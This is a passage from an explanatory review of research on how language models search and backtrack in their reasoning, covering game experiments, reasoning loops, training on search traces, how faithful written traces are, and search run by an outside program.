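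Models with larger trees won more games. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The model was otherwise identical, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of depth from that of breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. Breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025), while depth had no detectable effect (p = 0.82). The regression could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth, because it included only 14 models, several of them closely related, and depth and breadth rose together.

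They next tested which rule best predicted a model's move from its own tree. Each rule scores a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in an unblocked line. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the lines of play the model wrote out, then works backwards, assuming both players choose their best moves. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each first move.

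The myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules predicted different moves and one of them was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A mixed rule, which could give deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, gave them almost no weight. With a broader set of patterns, the weight was 0 for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may have made some use of deeper positions.

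The full-tree rule may have had a disadvantage in this comparison. If a model follows a candidate move as far as the opponent's reply, the rule scores a board on which the opponent has just gained a piece, but if the model stops at its own move, the rule scores a board on which the model has just gained one. The rule would therefore undervalue the moves a model favours if the model looks furthest ahead from those moves.

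A myopic player still takes the opponent into account, because the myopic rule counts the opponent's unblocked lines. Models that gave these threats more weight won more games. A player who always blocks the opponent's three in a row avoids an immediate loss without looking ahead to the opponent's winning move.

### The comparison with people

Earlier research on the same game estimated that people search 4 to 6 plies deep, with depth increasing with expertise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the language models search less deeply than people, but they acknowledge that the two figures come from different methods. The earlier researchers couldn't see the human players' search trees, so they inferred them by fitting a planning model to the moves people chose. The language models' depth was measured from the lines they wrote down, so it excludes any replies they anticipated without writing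 them, which the human estimate can include.

The comparison may also depend on how experienced the human players are. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people new to a game used quick, shallow simulation, so the language models might look less unusual when compared with beginners.

For these reasons, it would be a mistake to say that people look two or three times as far ahead as the language models. The evidence that they choose moves differently is stronger, because it is based on the moves of both people and models. A rule that searches the tree predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did, while the myopic rule was better at predicting the language models' moves.

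### Removing branches from the trace

A rule that predicts moves well may still not describe how the model chose them, so Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Before the edits, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled every paragraph of the traces by its purpose, the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it mentioned. In a check of 150 paragraphs, it found 98% of the moves a person had marked and gave 97% of those the same depth as the person had.

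The researchers always cut the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model could not copy its answer from them. They then cut the whole branch for the chosen move, including any paragraphs that compared it with other moves. Finally, they restored parts of the branch, first the paragraphs that mentioned only first moves, then those that mentioned only the opponent's replies. As a control, they did the same to the largest branch that the model had not chosen. After each edit, the model had to give its move almost immediately, with no room for new reasoning.

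The table shows how often the move changed in each of the three models.

| Edit | Chosen branch | Largest unchosen branch |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Restore paragraphs about first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also restore paragraphs about replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Cutting only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. So the reasoning about the chosen move clearly affected the choice, but the rest of its branch hardly mattered once the first-level paragraphs were restored. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deeper lookahead but do not act on it.

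That conclusion may be too strong, because a first-level paragraph can contain the result of a deeper search. Suppose a model works through several replies and then writes that the move at row 2, column 4 "looks strong". Because that sentence mentions only a first move, the researchers would restore it without the analysis behind it, and the model could then repeat its earlier choice. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need the deeper text to be available when it makes its final choice. To show that the deeper text had no influence earlier, the researchers would also have to remove such verdicts, or change the outcome of a deep line and let the model continue reasoning from there.

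Mentioning the move may also account for part of the effect. Cutting the whole branch removes nearly every sign that the model considered the move, while restoring the first-level paragraphs names the move again. A control that restored only the name, without any evaluation, would help test this. Even with the whole branch missing, the models chose the same move in 40% to 68% of cases, so they could often find it from the board or from their opening survey of threats.

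### Is it sensible to ignore lookahead?

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the myopia. A model may be unable to collect the values of many positions from a long text and combine them correctly. It may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Or it may be right to ignore its deeper lines because they are unreliable.

That last explanation is plausible because errors in tracking the board build up with depth, just as omissions do. If a model updates the board correctly 90% of the time, it has the right position after six plies only 53% of the time. Working backwards from the final positions can make these errors more harmful, since a single position wrongly scored as a win can decide the move. A player with such poor lookahead might do better to rely on a quick evaluation of the current board.

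On this reading, the wasted text is a sign of drift rather than poor planning. Researchers could test this by having a program keep the board up to date while the model reasons. If the model then relied more on its deeper lines, it probably ignored them before because they were unreliable. If it still ignored them, the problem would more likely be in how it combines the results.

### Why breadth helps in one game and concentration in another

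In four-in-a-row, the models that considered more first moves won more often, whereas in *TsuGO* success was associated with concentrating on one move. The games partly explain the difference. Many moves in four-in-a-row are good enough, and a common way to lose is to overlook the one square that blocks a line. A model can quickly judge another candidate by looking for such patterns, so considering more moves takes little extra work and makes the model less likely to miss that square.

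A life-and-death problem usually has only one or two correct first moves, and the wrong ones often look just as good until the opponent finds the strongest reply. A model therefore learns little from a quick look at ten candidates and has to follow the promising ones further. The 24 game is more like four-in-a-row, because a failed attempt takes only a line of text and is immediately obvious from the total.

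The studies also measure different things. Chen and colleagues count all candidates, good or bad. *TsuGO* rewards concentration only on the correct move, and a model that concentrates entirely on a wrong one scores 0. The *TsuGO* results therefore don't show that considering fewer moves would help.

On problems without options, KataGo explored more first moves than any of the language models, about eight to ten on average. On the hard ones, it still gave a third of its visits to the correct move, while only 8% of Kimi's tree lay under that move. KataGo could explore widely because its network helped direct more of the search to promising candidates.

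## Switching, repetition and directness in mathematics and research tasks

A mathematics problem has no fixed list of permitted moves, so researchers can't compare a model's reasoning with a complete search tree, as they can in the 24 game. They can still count how often a model changes its approach, repeats itself or abandons a branch, and compare those counts between right and wrong answers.

### Abandoning a sound start

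*Thoughts Are All over the Place* defines underthinking as dropping a promising line of reasoning before following it far enough. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, recognised that two equations described ellipses and set them equal, which was a sound start. It dropped this approach after 411 tokens, went through 24 more lines of reasoning in about 7,270 tokens, and finally guessed.

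To detect changes of approach, the researchers read some of QwQ's responses and collected phrases, such as "alternatively", that signalled a change. They then used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to find these phrases in each response and judge whether each marked a real change. They counted the text between two changes as one thought. Wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more changes of approach.

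The researchers then tested whether the abandoned thoughts could have worked. They gave each thought, with the problem and the correct answer, to two models trained on R1's outputs, and had each model rate its confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if at least one model gave it the highest rating. By this test, more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought.

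That figure is probably too high. When the researchers tested the method on the final thoughts of 55 wrong answers, it accepted about 18% of them as correct. If it erred independently at that rate, it would accept at least one of six unsound thoughts about 70% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, which would lower this number, but a long response still contains many thoughts that the method could wrongly accept. A judge that is given the correct answer may also supply an idea that the thought lacked.

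### Penalising the switch

The researchers next made switching less likely, without further training the model, by subtracting 3 from the score of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This cut the weight of those words to about a twentieth. The table gives accuracy, averaged over 32 answers per problem, and the average number of switching words per answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

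| Model and test | Accuracy without → with penalty | Switching words without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| 32B model distilled from R1, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

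Accuracy rose in all five cases, so some of the switches were probably harmful. But larger drops in switching words didn't always come with larger gains. QwQ improved most on AIME, where its switching words fell least, while R1 used less than half as many switching words and gained one percentage point. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so some of these differences could be noise. A model can also change its approach without using a penalised word.

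Instructions worked less well than the penalty. When the researchers told R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, it used slightly fewer switching words (12.0 instead of 13.8), but its accuracy fell to 72.4%. Premature switching seems to be a real fault, but even with the penalty, QwQ got more than half of its AIME answers wrong.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Hard problems lead to both more switching and more mistakes, so the two would be correlated even if switching did no harm. Feng and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each answer only with the same model's other answers to the same question. They collected 16 answers to each question from each of ten reasoning models.

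Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each chain of thought into a graph and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned branches. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps marked this way. For all ten models, in both mathematics and science, answers with a lower fraction were more often right. Shorter answers and answers with a smaller share of text reviewing earlier steps also tended to be better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where its answers were more often right when it reviewed more. The position of the first failed step made little or no difference.

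Choosing the answer with the lowest fraction, out of 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem, raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing at random. Feng and colleagues describe this as causal evidence, but the selection doesn't change any of the answers, so it relies on the same correlation as before. Their experiment with deleting failed branches, which raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, is better evidence of causation because it changed the text from which the model continued.

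A low failed-step fraction indicates directness, which is different from systematic search. On the seven-state tree, a depth-first search that examines A, A1 and A2 before it finds B1 has a fraction of 50%, counting the start state. A lucky guess has a fraction of zero. The guess is better if the task needs only one answer, but if the task is to find every solution or show that none exists, a perfect search may consist almost entirely of failed steps.

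### Better models that return more often

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, present evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They averaged a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) over each line of reasoning, then used these averages to sort the lines from a whole set of problems into 200 clusters. A trace contains a cycle if it leaves a cluster and later returns to it.

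A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 returned to its most-visited cluster about five times per problem, far more often than the ordinary model it came from. Among four distilled models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones had more of these returns and higher accuracy on AIME 2024. Such returns, or cycles, were also more common on harder problems. The researchers conclude that returning to earlier steps helps a model refine its reasoning. They note as an exception that every trace from the 14-billion-parameter model contained a cycle, while not all traces from the more accurate 32-billion model did, and that the smaller model sometimes switched languages mid-reasoning.

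These cycles differ from revisits as Lu and colleagues define them. A cluster groups steps of a similar kind, such as multiplications, additions or sentences that begin with "Wait". In the 24 game, 13 × 2 and a later 12 × 8 could fall into the same cluster although they lead to different states. Longer traces are also more likely to return to one of the 200 clusters, and a reasoning model's traces are usually much longer than an ordinary model's.

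The two studies also make different comparisons. Feng and colleagues compare one model's several answers to the same question, whereas Minegishi and colleagues compare different models. Their results could both be true, because a strong model might return to earlier kinds of step more often than a weak one and still do best on a given question when it takes a direct route.

### When a return is a check

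Going back to an earlier state is useful if the first visit might have contained a mistake. Suppose a model gets a calculation wrong 5% of the time and, when it recalculates, always confirms a correct result. If it repeats 10% of its mistakes, a matching second result lowers the chance of an error to about 0.5%. If it repeats 80% of them, the chance falls only to about 4%. A check is therefore most useful when it uses a different method, and a third or fourth check by the same method may add almost nothing.

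In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined 400 of R1's reasoning traces, from mathematics and three other kinds of task. R1 typically reached an interim answer and then reconsidered it in a series of further cycles, which they found both useful and wasteful. In some cycles it tried a new approach, but in many it went back over one it had already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

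In one problem, R1 had to seat eight people around a table with Pierre, Rosa and Thomas together. It first treated the three as a block, which gives 5! × 3! = 720 seatings, the correct answer. It then fixed Pierre's seat, placed Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and got 240. This method counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. Including those with Pierre at either end gives 720. Trying a second method was a sensible check, and the disagreement was a good reason to look again, but in its 13th cycle R1 repeated the second calculation with the same restriction and got 240 again.

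Marjanović and colleagues measure rumination partly by the share of five-word sequences that a trace repeats. This share rose with problem difficulty, and they report "some evidence" that it was higher in wrong answers. Hard problems may produce both repetition and mistakes, so this measure, like *ReJump*'s forgetting rate, can't show on its own that repetition causes mistakes. It also can't distinguish a check from a lapse if the wording is the same.

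They looked more closely at length, using 50 answers to each AIME 2024 problem, and found that accuracy tended to rise with trace length up to a point and then fall. They suggest that in very long traces R1 either never found the right approach or found the right answer and then wrongly rejected it. In the first case, the length would result from the failure rather than cause it. In the second, checking would cause the failure, since a solver that keeps testing a correct answer with an unreliable method may eventually reject it.

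They also tested the memory a model would need to avoid accidental revisits. They asked R1 to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems and then restate the fact. When R1 had stated a fact at the start, it recalled that fact nearly 85% of the time. This is easier than noticing a repeated state, because the prompt specified in advance what R1 would have to remember.

### Why a model gets stuck

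Wolf and colleagues counted AIME 2025 traces that went back to a point the model had already found wrong. A reasoning loop is an extreme case, in which the model keeps going back without stopping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower test, counting a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appears at least 20 times.

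Looping was most common at low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. On AIME 2024 and 2025 at temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned to imitate QwQ-32B's reasoning, looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B itself looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of its responses to the easiest problems and 51% to the hardest.

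A student that learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would not loop more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute many loops to imperfect learning and propose two ways it could cause them.

In the first, going back is easier to learn than going forward. Suppose a teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it will divide the 70% among them and give each 14%. Returning to the start is easy to recognise, so it keeps its 30%. If the student always takes the most likely option, it will then go back every time, although the teacher usually goes forward. Three possible steps are enough, since each would get about 23%.

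The researchers trained small models from scratch on a graph with this structure, with five paths leading away from a central point and only one reaching the goal. At temperature zero, the model reached the goal 5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It spent most of its steps moving between the start and the centre. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the correct one easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

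The second cause is that a model repeats its own mistakes. In the training examples, one of the five paths was chosen at random, and each failure led back to the centre for another random choice. The trained model gave the paths nearly equal probabilities, but its small errors persisted. On successive visits to the centre, the same path was the most likely choice 80% of the time. At temperature zero, the model visited the same path about 12 times per problem on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. With some randomness, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

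OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar when it had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. Several times, it misapplied the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again. Starting again was reasonable, but it didn't help because the model repeated the same mistake.

A small change to the training examples removed the second kind of loop. The change made each path ten percentage points less likely to be chosen once the example had visited it. At temperature zero, the resulting model never repeated a path and always reached the goal. It had learned to use its own text as its only record of visited paths. This shows that a model generating text one token at a time can avoid revisiting paths, at least when it has only five short ones to track.

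Raising the temperature breaks many loops but doesn't correct what the model has learned. In a version of the first experiment where the training examples also explored wrong paths, the model took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, whereas a perfect learner would take 25. Loops also become harder to leave as they continue, because each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to another.

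The graph experiments show that these causes are possible, but the evidence from real models is more limited. In one case, the researchers cut off a trace by OpenThinker3-1.5B where its final loop began and had QwQ-32B continue it. QwQ made substantial progress without looping, so the text alone did not make repetition inevitable.

### Shorter reasoning in newer models

Much of this evidence comes from R1, QwQ and small models trained to imitate them, and later models don't all behave alike. Marjanović and colleagues tested two newer models on MATH-500. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reasoned much like R1, but GPT-OSS-120B wrote far shorter traces without the repeated reconsideration. Strong reasoning therefore doesn't require long rounds of self-checking. In both models, traces that led to right answers still tended to be shorter than those that led to wrong ones.

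*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) found that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was shorter and branched less than that of other frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the model seems to have a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

A shorter trace could mean that a model finds the right approach sooner, or that it does some of its search without writing it down. In either case, the trace would probably score well on the failed-step fraction and on measures of repetition. As models write less, these measures will become less informative about how the models search. A task that requires every solution would still be informative, because the final answer could be checked for missing solutions.

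### From mathematics to research work

In research, the researcher often has to decide what to try and when the result is good enough. The experiments on switching and failed steps used questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about this kind of judgement.

Marjanović and colleagues tried R1 on some tasks closer to research. When they asked for pictures made of text characters, R1 often started again from scratch instead of improving a draft, or left out parts it had already identified. On a test of writing code for large existing programs, R1 scored 36.6%, the same as DeepSeek-V3, and in some of its failures it kept returning to the same impasse, seemingly without end.

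A model could also fail in almost the opposite way to underthinking, by settling for its first attempt and changing its approach too rarely. The likely harm is that it would never examine the alternatives.

The risk probably depends on feedback. An experiment returns a result that the model didn't write, and a bad result is a clear reason to try something else. A written analysis gives no such signal unless the model can criticise its own work. Researchers could test a model that stops early by giving it an independent score after each draft. If it then explored further, it had probably lacked a reason to continue, but if it still stopped early, the problem would more likely be how it generates alternatives.

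## Training models to search, and running the search outside the model

Ordinary training text contains few failed attempts, so a model that wanders may have seen few examples of systematic search. Some researchers have tried to supply such examples by training models on the steps of classical search programs. Others leave the model unchanged and have a program keep track of the search.

### Learning from a program's search

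In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on search traces before reasoning models appeared. They used Countdown, a version of the 24 game in which the target number varies. A program attempted 500,000 four-number puzzles, using 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, and wrote out the states it visited as text. One model with 250 million parameters learned to produce these traces, including the dead ends. A second model of the same size was trained only on the correct steps.

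In one example, the target is 18 and the numbers are 24, 36, 44 and 74. The version with only correct steps has three calculations: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The search version lists five possible opening moves and five continuations of each before it reaches 30 − 12 = 18. It labels each state with its place in the tree, counting from zero, so "#0,4,1" is the second continuation of the fifth opening move. It repeats the label when the search moves to that state, so a model can read its current position from the text.

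On puzzles with new combinations of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51% and the other model solved 26%, although only 57% of those training searches had ended in a solution. The first model also kept track of its states well, with an error rate of 0.8% in exploring them.

So a small model can learn to carry out a search in text, though the search method it learned from was not fully systematic. In the example trace, seven of the 25 states with two numbers left repeat earlier ones. For instance, {6, 24} appears after both 36 − 30 and 44 − 38. Gandhi and colleagues mention cycle checks as a possible addition.

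### One long search or several short attempts

The comparison favoured the model trained on searches, because one of its traces could contain dozens of attempts at a puzzle, while the other model got only one attempt. If the other model had a 26% chance of solving each puzzle, it would solve nearly 60% of them given three independent attempts. The gain would be smaller in practice because real puzzles vary in difficulty. Even so, a fair test has to give both models the same amount of computation.

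Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained one small model on the traces of a depth-first search and another only on solutions. The first wrote one long trace per puzzle. The second made independent attempts until it had used as much computation as the first, and it succeeded if any attempt was right. The independent attempts did better on Countdown, but the long trace did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

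Qin and colleagues found two reasons for the result on Countdown. The first is that the model trained on searches copied the weaknesses of its teacher, the depth-first program, which solved only 57% of the puzzles. That model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program, and increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help. The model trained on solutions found its own shortcuts and solved most of its puzzles in fewer than ten attempts.

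The second reason is that the long traces contained steps the model didn't need to write. When the researchers left one intermediate step out of the training traces, the resulting model did about as well as the independent attempts. It had evidently learned to do that step without writing it down.

Sudoku differs from Countdown mainly in how many moves a solution takes. A Countdown attempt takes three moves, so starting again loses little. These Sudoku puzzles begin with only about 20 of their 81 cells filled in, and starting again discards every correct cell the model has added. The depth-first program also provided better training examples for Sudoku, since it solved 98% of the puzzles. In both games, a program can easily pick out a right answer from many attempts. Independent attempts would be less useful without such a check.

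### What a reward changes

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further, using reinforcement learning on puzzles the models had already seen. The model trained on searches now solved nearly 70% of puzzles, well above the 57% solved by the depth-first program it had learned from, and the puzzles that were hard for it no longer matched those that were hard for the program. The model trained on solutions improved to just over 40% on a single attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped little.

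Gandhi and colleagues had seen a smaller gain of the same kind, about five or six percentage points, from further training on correct answers. The improved models solved 36% of a sample of training puzzles that the search program had failed on, but only 4% of those that none of its 12 strategies could solve. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) gave the same kind of model part of the solution as a hint. The model could continue from the hint and succeed, but the traces were unlike what it would write unaided, and training on them directly risked damaging its ability to search.

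In these experiments, training with rewards made the models better at finding one answer, partly by moving them away from the orderly procedure they had learned. That suits a game that asks for only one answer. Teaching a model to search a whole tree would require a reward that depends on coverage, such as one that deducts points for each solution the model misses or for wrongly declaring a puzzle unsolvable.

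### Is the written search the real one?

So far, models have seemed to search by writing out steps. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this assumption in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on records of A* searches, each followed by the route found. In these records, a "create" entry adds a cell to the queue, with its distance from the start and its estimated distance from the goal, and a "close" entry marks a cell as finished. A program can replay the entries and reject the record at the first illegal one, such as closing a cell that was never in the queue.

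They trained other models on examples with swapped traces. Each example still gave the correct route through its maze, but the trace before the route was a genuine A* record of a different maze. The table shows how both kinds of model did on mazes like the ones in their training, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
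|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | correct | 80% → 90% | 97% → 98% |
| Corridors without loops | swapped | 83% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | correct | 56% → 89% | 81% → 43% |
| Randomly placed walls | swapped | 89% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

A model trained only on corridor mazes and their routes, without traces, solved 10%. So the traces helped a great deal, but they didn't have to describe the maze. A model trained on swapped traces must work out the route without relying on what its text means. The extra tokens may let it do more computation. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content.

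Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in every case, but on one kind of maze it roughly halved the share of valid traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that this is unsurprising, because most training of this kind rewards the answer regardless of the text before it.

A single wrong entry makes a trace invalid, so some of the figures make the models' searches look worse than they are. On corridor mazes that needed an A* record of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 52% of one model's correct answers had a valid trace. Each entry takes five tokens, so a record of that length has about 850 entries. If errors were independent, an error rate of one entry in 1,300 would produce that result. Many of the rejected traces may therefore be correct except for one entry. This doesn't apply to the swapped traces, which were for the wrong maze.

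Training on irrelevant traces also forced the model to learn to answer without them, whereas a reasoning model may rely on what it writes, as models did in the four-in-a-row experiment. Valmeekam and colleagues did get largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on the same kinds of data.

This means that someone auditing a trace can't prove from the written search alone whether the search that produced the answer was faulty. The eight kinds of fault that Lu and colleagues catalogued are faults in the written text, so they are most informative when the text is itself the requested answer, such as a list of every arrangement.

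### Reconsidering without words

Some models reason without writing intermediate steps. Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters, passes its internal state through the same few layers many times before it answers. Its training lets it answer after any number of passes, so researchers can read off its answer after each one. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tracked these answers over 30 passes on 260 four-option questions.

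When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". It backtracked like this in 32% of cases. Cui and Ye define backtracking as preferring one answer for at least three passes in a row, then another for at least three, and ending on the second. In 72% of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The model also took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

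Cases with backtracking ended in the right answer more often than cases without it, but only 52% of the reversals led to the right option. The two groups also contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that backtracking caused the difference in accuracy.

This is search only in a loose sense, because the question supplies all four candidates and the model doesn't have to generate states or return to an unfinished branch. A gradual shift in the evidence could produce the same pattern as deliberately trying one answer and rejecting it. The study does show that a model can switch answers without any sign of the switch in its written output.

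Qin and colleagues' shortened traces bear more directly on systematic search, because the model left a real step of a tree search out of its written trace and still solved as many puzzles. When a written search omits a branch, then, the model may have examined that branch silently. An auditor could test this by building a variant of the puzzle whose only solution lies in the omitted branch. If the model still finds the solution, the omission was harmless.

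### Keeping the tree in a program

When an outside program runs the search, we know which record guides it, because the program chooses the next state from its own list. *Tree of Thoughts* works this way, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its control algorithm as external to the model. The program stores the tree and selects which states to keep, while the model suggests moves and evaluates the results.

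Suppose the program starts with {2, 8, 12, 13} and prompts the model for possible first moves. The model generates seven moves. The program then prompts the model to rate each resulting state three times. To rank the states, the program converts the ratings to numbers, which in this example are 2 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible". The ratings are invented for illustration.

| Move | Numbers left | Three ratings | Total | Kept? |
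|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 12 = 1 | {1, 2, 8} | sure, sure, sure | 6 | yes |
| 13 + 2 = 15 | {8, 12, 15} | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 | yes |
| 12 × 2 = 24 | {8, 13, 24} | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | yes |
| 12 − 8 = 4 | {2, 4, 13} | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | yes |
| 12 + 13 = 25 | {2, 8, 25} | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 | yes |
| 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | {4, 12, 13} | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 | no |
| 12 × 13 = 156 | {2, 8, 156} | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | no |

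The program keeps the best five states, asks for moves from each, and ranks all the results together. After one more round, each surviving state has a single number left. Three of the five states in the table are dead ends, including {8, 13, 24}, where the solver has reached 24 too early and still has to use the 8 and the 13. These dead ends don't prevent a solution as long as a state like {1, 2, 8} also survives.

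Each request contains the current numbers, so the model doesn't have to remember its place in the search or reconstruct an earlier state. But *Tree of Thoughts* takes the leftover numbers from the model's text, so an arithmetic mistake can still make them wrong. Having a program do the arithmetic would prevent this.

*Tree of Thoughts* raised GPT-4's success rate on 100 fairly hard puzzles from 4% with a single chain of thought to 74%. Counting a puzzle as solved if any of 100 chains succeeded gave 49%. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first move. The improvement took a lot of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 70 states visited per puzzle, with four model calls for each, or about 280 calls in all. DeepSeek-R1's results in *ReJump* show that reasoning models no longer need the method for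 this game.

### Omissions in an outside search

An outside program can still miss a solution if it lets the model decide what to discard. *Tree of Thoughts* also tested GPT-4 on small crosswords, where the program abandoned a grid as soon as the model judged a clue impossible to fill. GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda", so it could reject a correct grid. Without this pruning, the program reached the full solution to three puzzles that it had missed with pruning, but it did worse overall because it spent many of its 100 steps on hopeless grids.

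*How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared searches run outside the model with plain search programs on 100 puzzles from the 24 game. The paper's own method, SEAL, first prompts the model to solve the puzzle directly from its current state and checks the answer. If that fails, SEAL lists the next states, drops those the model rates as hopeless, and continues from the most promising one. The beam search in the table works like *Tree of Thoughts*, and its figures are averages over three models.

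| Method | Puzzles solved | States examined on average |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100% | 1,623 |
| Depth-first search that skips visited states | 100% | 1,385 |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 3,429 |
| Breadth-first search that skips visited states | 100% | 1,306 |
| Beam search guided by a model | 54% | 95 |
| SEAL with GPT-4o | 99% | 66 |

Skipping visited states reduced the work by 15% for depth-first search and 62% for breadth-first search. The reduction is probably larger for breadth-first search because it has to list whole levels, including duplicates, before it can reach a solution.

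A variant called SEAL-C first tries the moves the model suggests and, if they all fail, goes through every other legal move. Poor suggestions can slow the search down but can't make it miss a solution. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, SEAL-C solved every puzzle at all three levels of difficulty while examining far fewer states than a plain search.

Examining fewer states doesn't necessarily take less computation. A program can examine 1,623 states of the 24 game in a fraction of a second, whereas SEAL may need several calls to a language model for each of the 66 states it examines. The reduction matters more on larger trees. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, depth-first search examined about 18,500 states on average, while SEAL examined between 69 and 161.

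Lin and colleagues also described SEAL's strategies in the prompt and had the model carry out the search in its own text. GPT-4o improved from 13% to 31%, far below the 99% it reached when a program applied the same strategies. The program also checked answers exactly and could call the model many times, so better bookkeeping accounts for only part of this gap. QwQ-32B-Preview improved from 62% to 70% and DeepSeek-R1 from 85% to 95%, but the researchers tested R1 on only 20 puzzles, so it solved just two more.

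### When a larger budget makes the answers worse

A search program that relies on estimates may find fewer solutions when given a bigger budget. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) studied a form of Monte Carlo tree search modelled on AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. A language model, the fairly old Llama2-7B, suggests the next line of reasoning, and a second network estimates the chance that this line will lead to a right answer. The researchers tested the method on the 24 game and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and compared it with their own version, ReSCALE.

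| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | 24 game, AlphaZero-style | 24 game, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

They examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that the AlphaZero-style search had visited a few moves repeatedly and neglected the rest. It then favoured the move with the most visits. A larger budget made the imbalance worse, because the extra rounds went mostly to moves already ahead.

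ReSCALE uses a fixed schedule, called sequential halving, to decide how many times to try each first move. With eight candidates and 24 rounds, it tries each candidate once and drops the worst four. It then tries the remaining four twice each, drops two, and tries the last two four times each before choosing between them. This prevents a move that looks good early on from using up the rounds before the others have been tried. ReSCALE also adds some randomness to the choice of candidates. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the randomness lowered it by 1.7.

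GSM8K provides the stronger evidence, because the drop on the 24 game is only 1.4 points and results at the same budget varied by about one point with the search settings. The study used only one small model, but it shows that a program with a perfect record of its tree can still divide its effort badly if it relies too heavily on early estimates.

### Penalising familiar lines of reasoning
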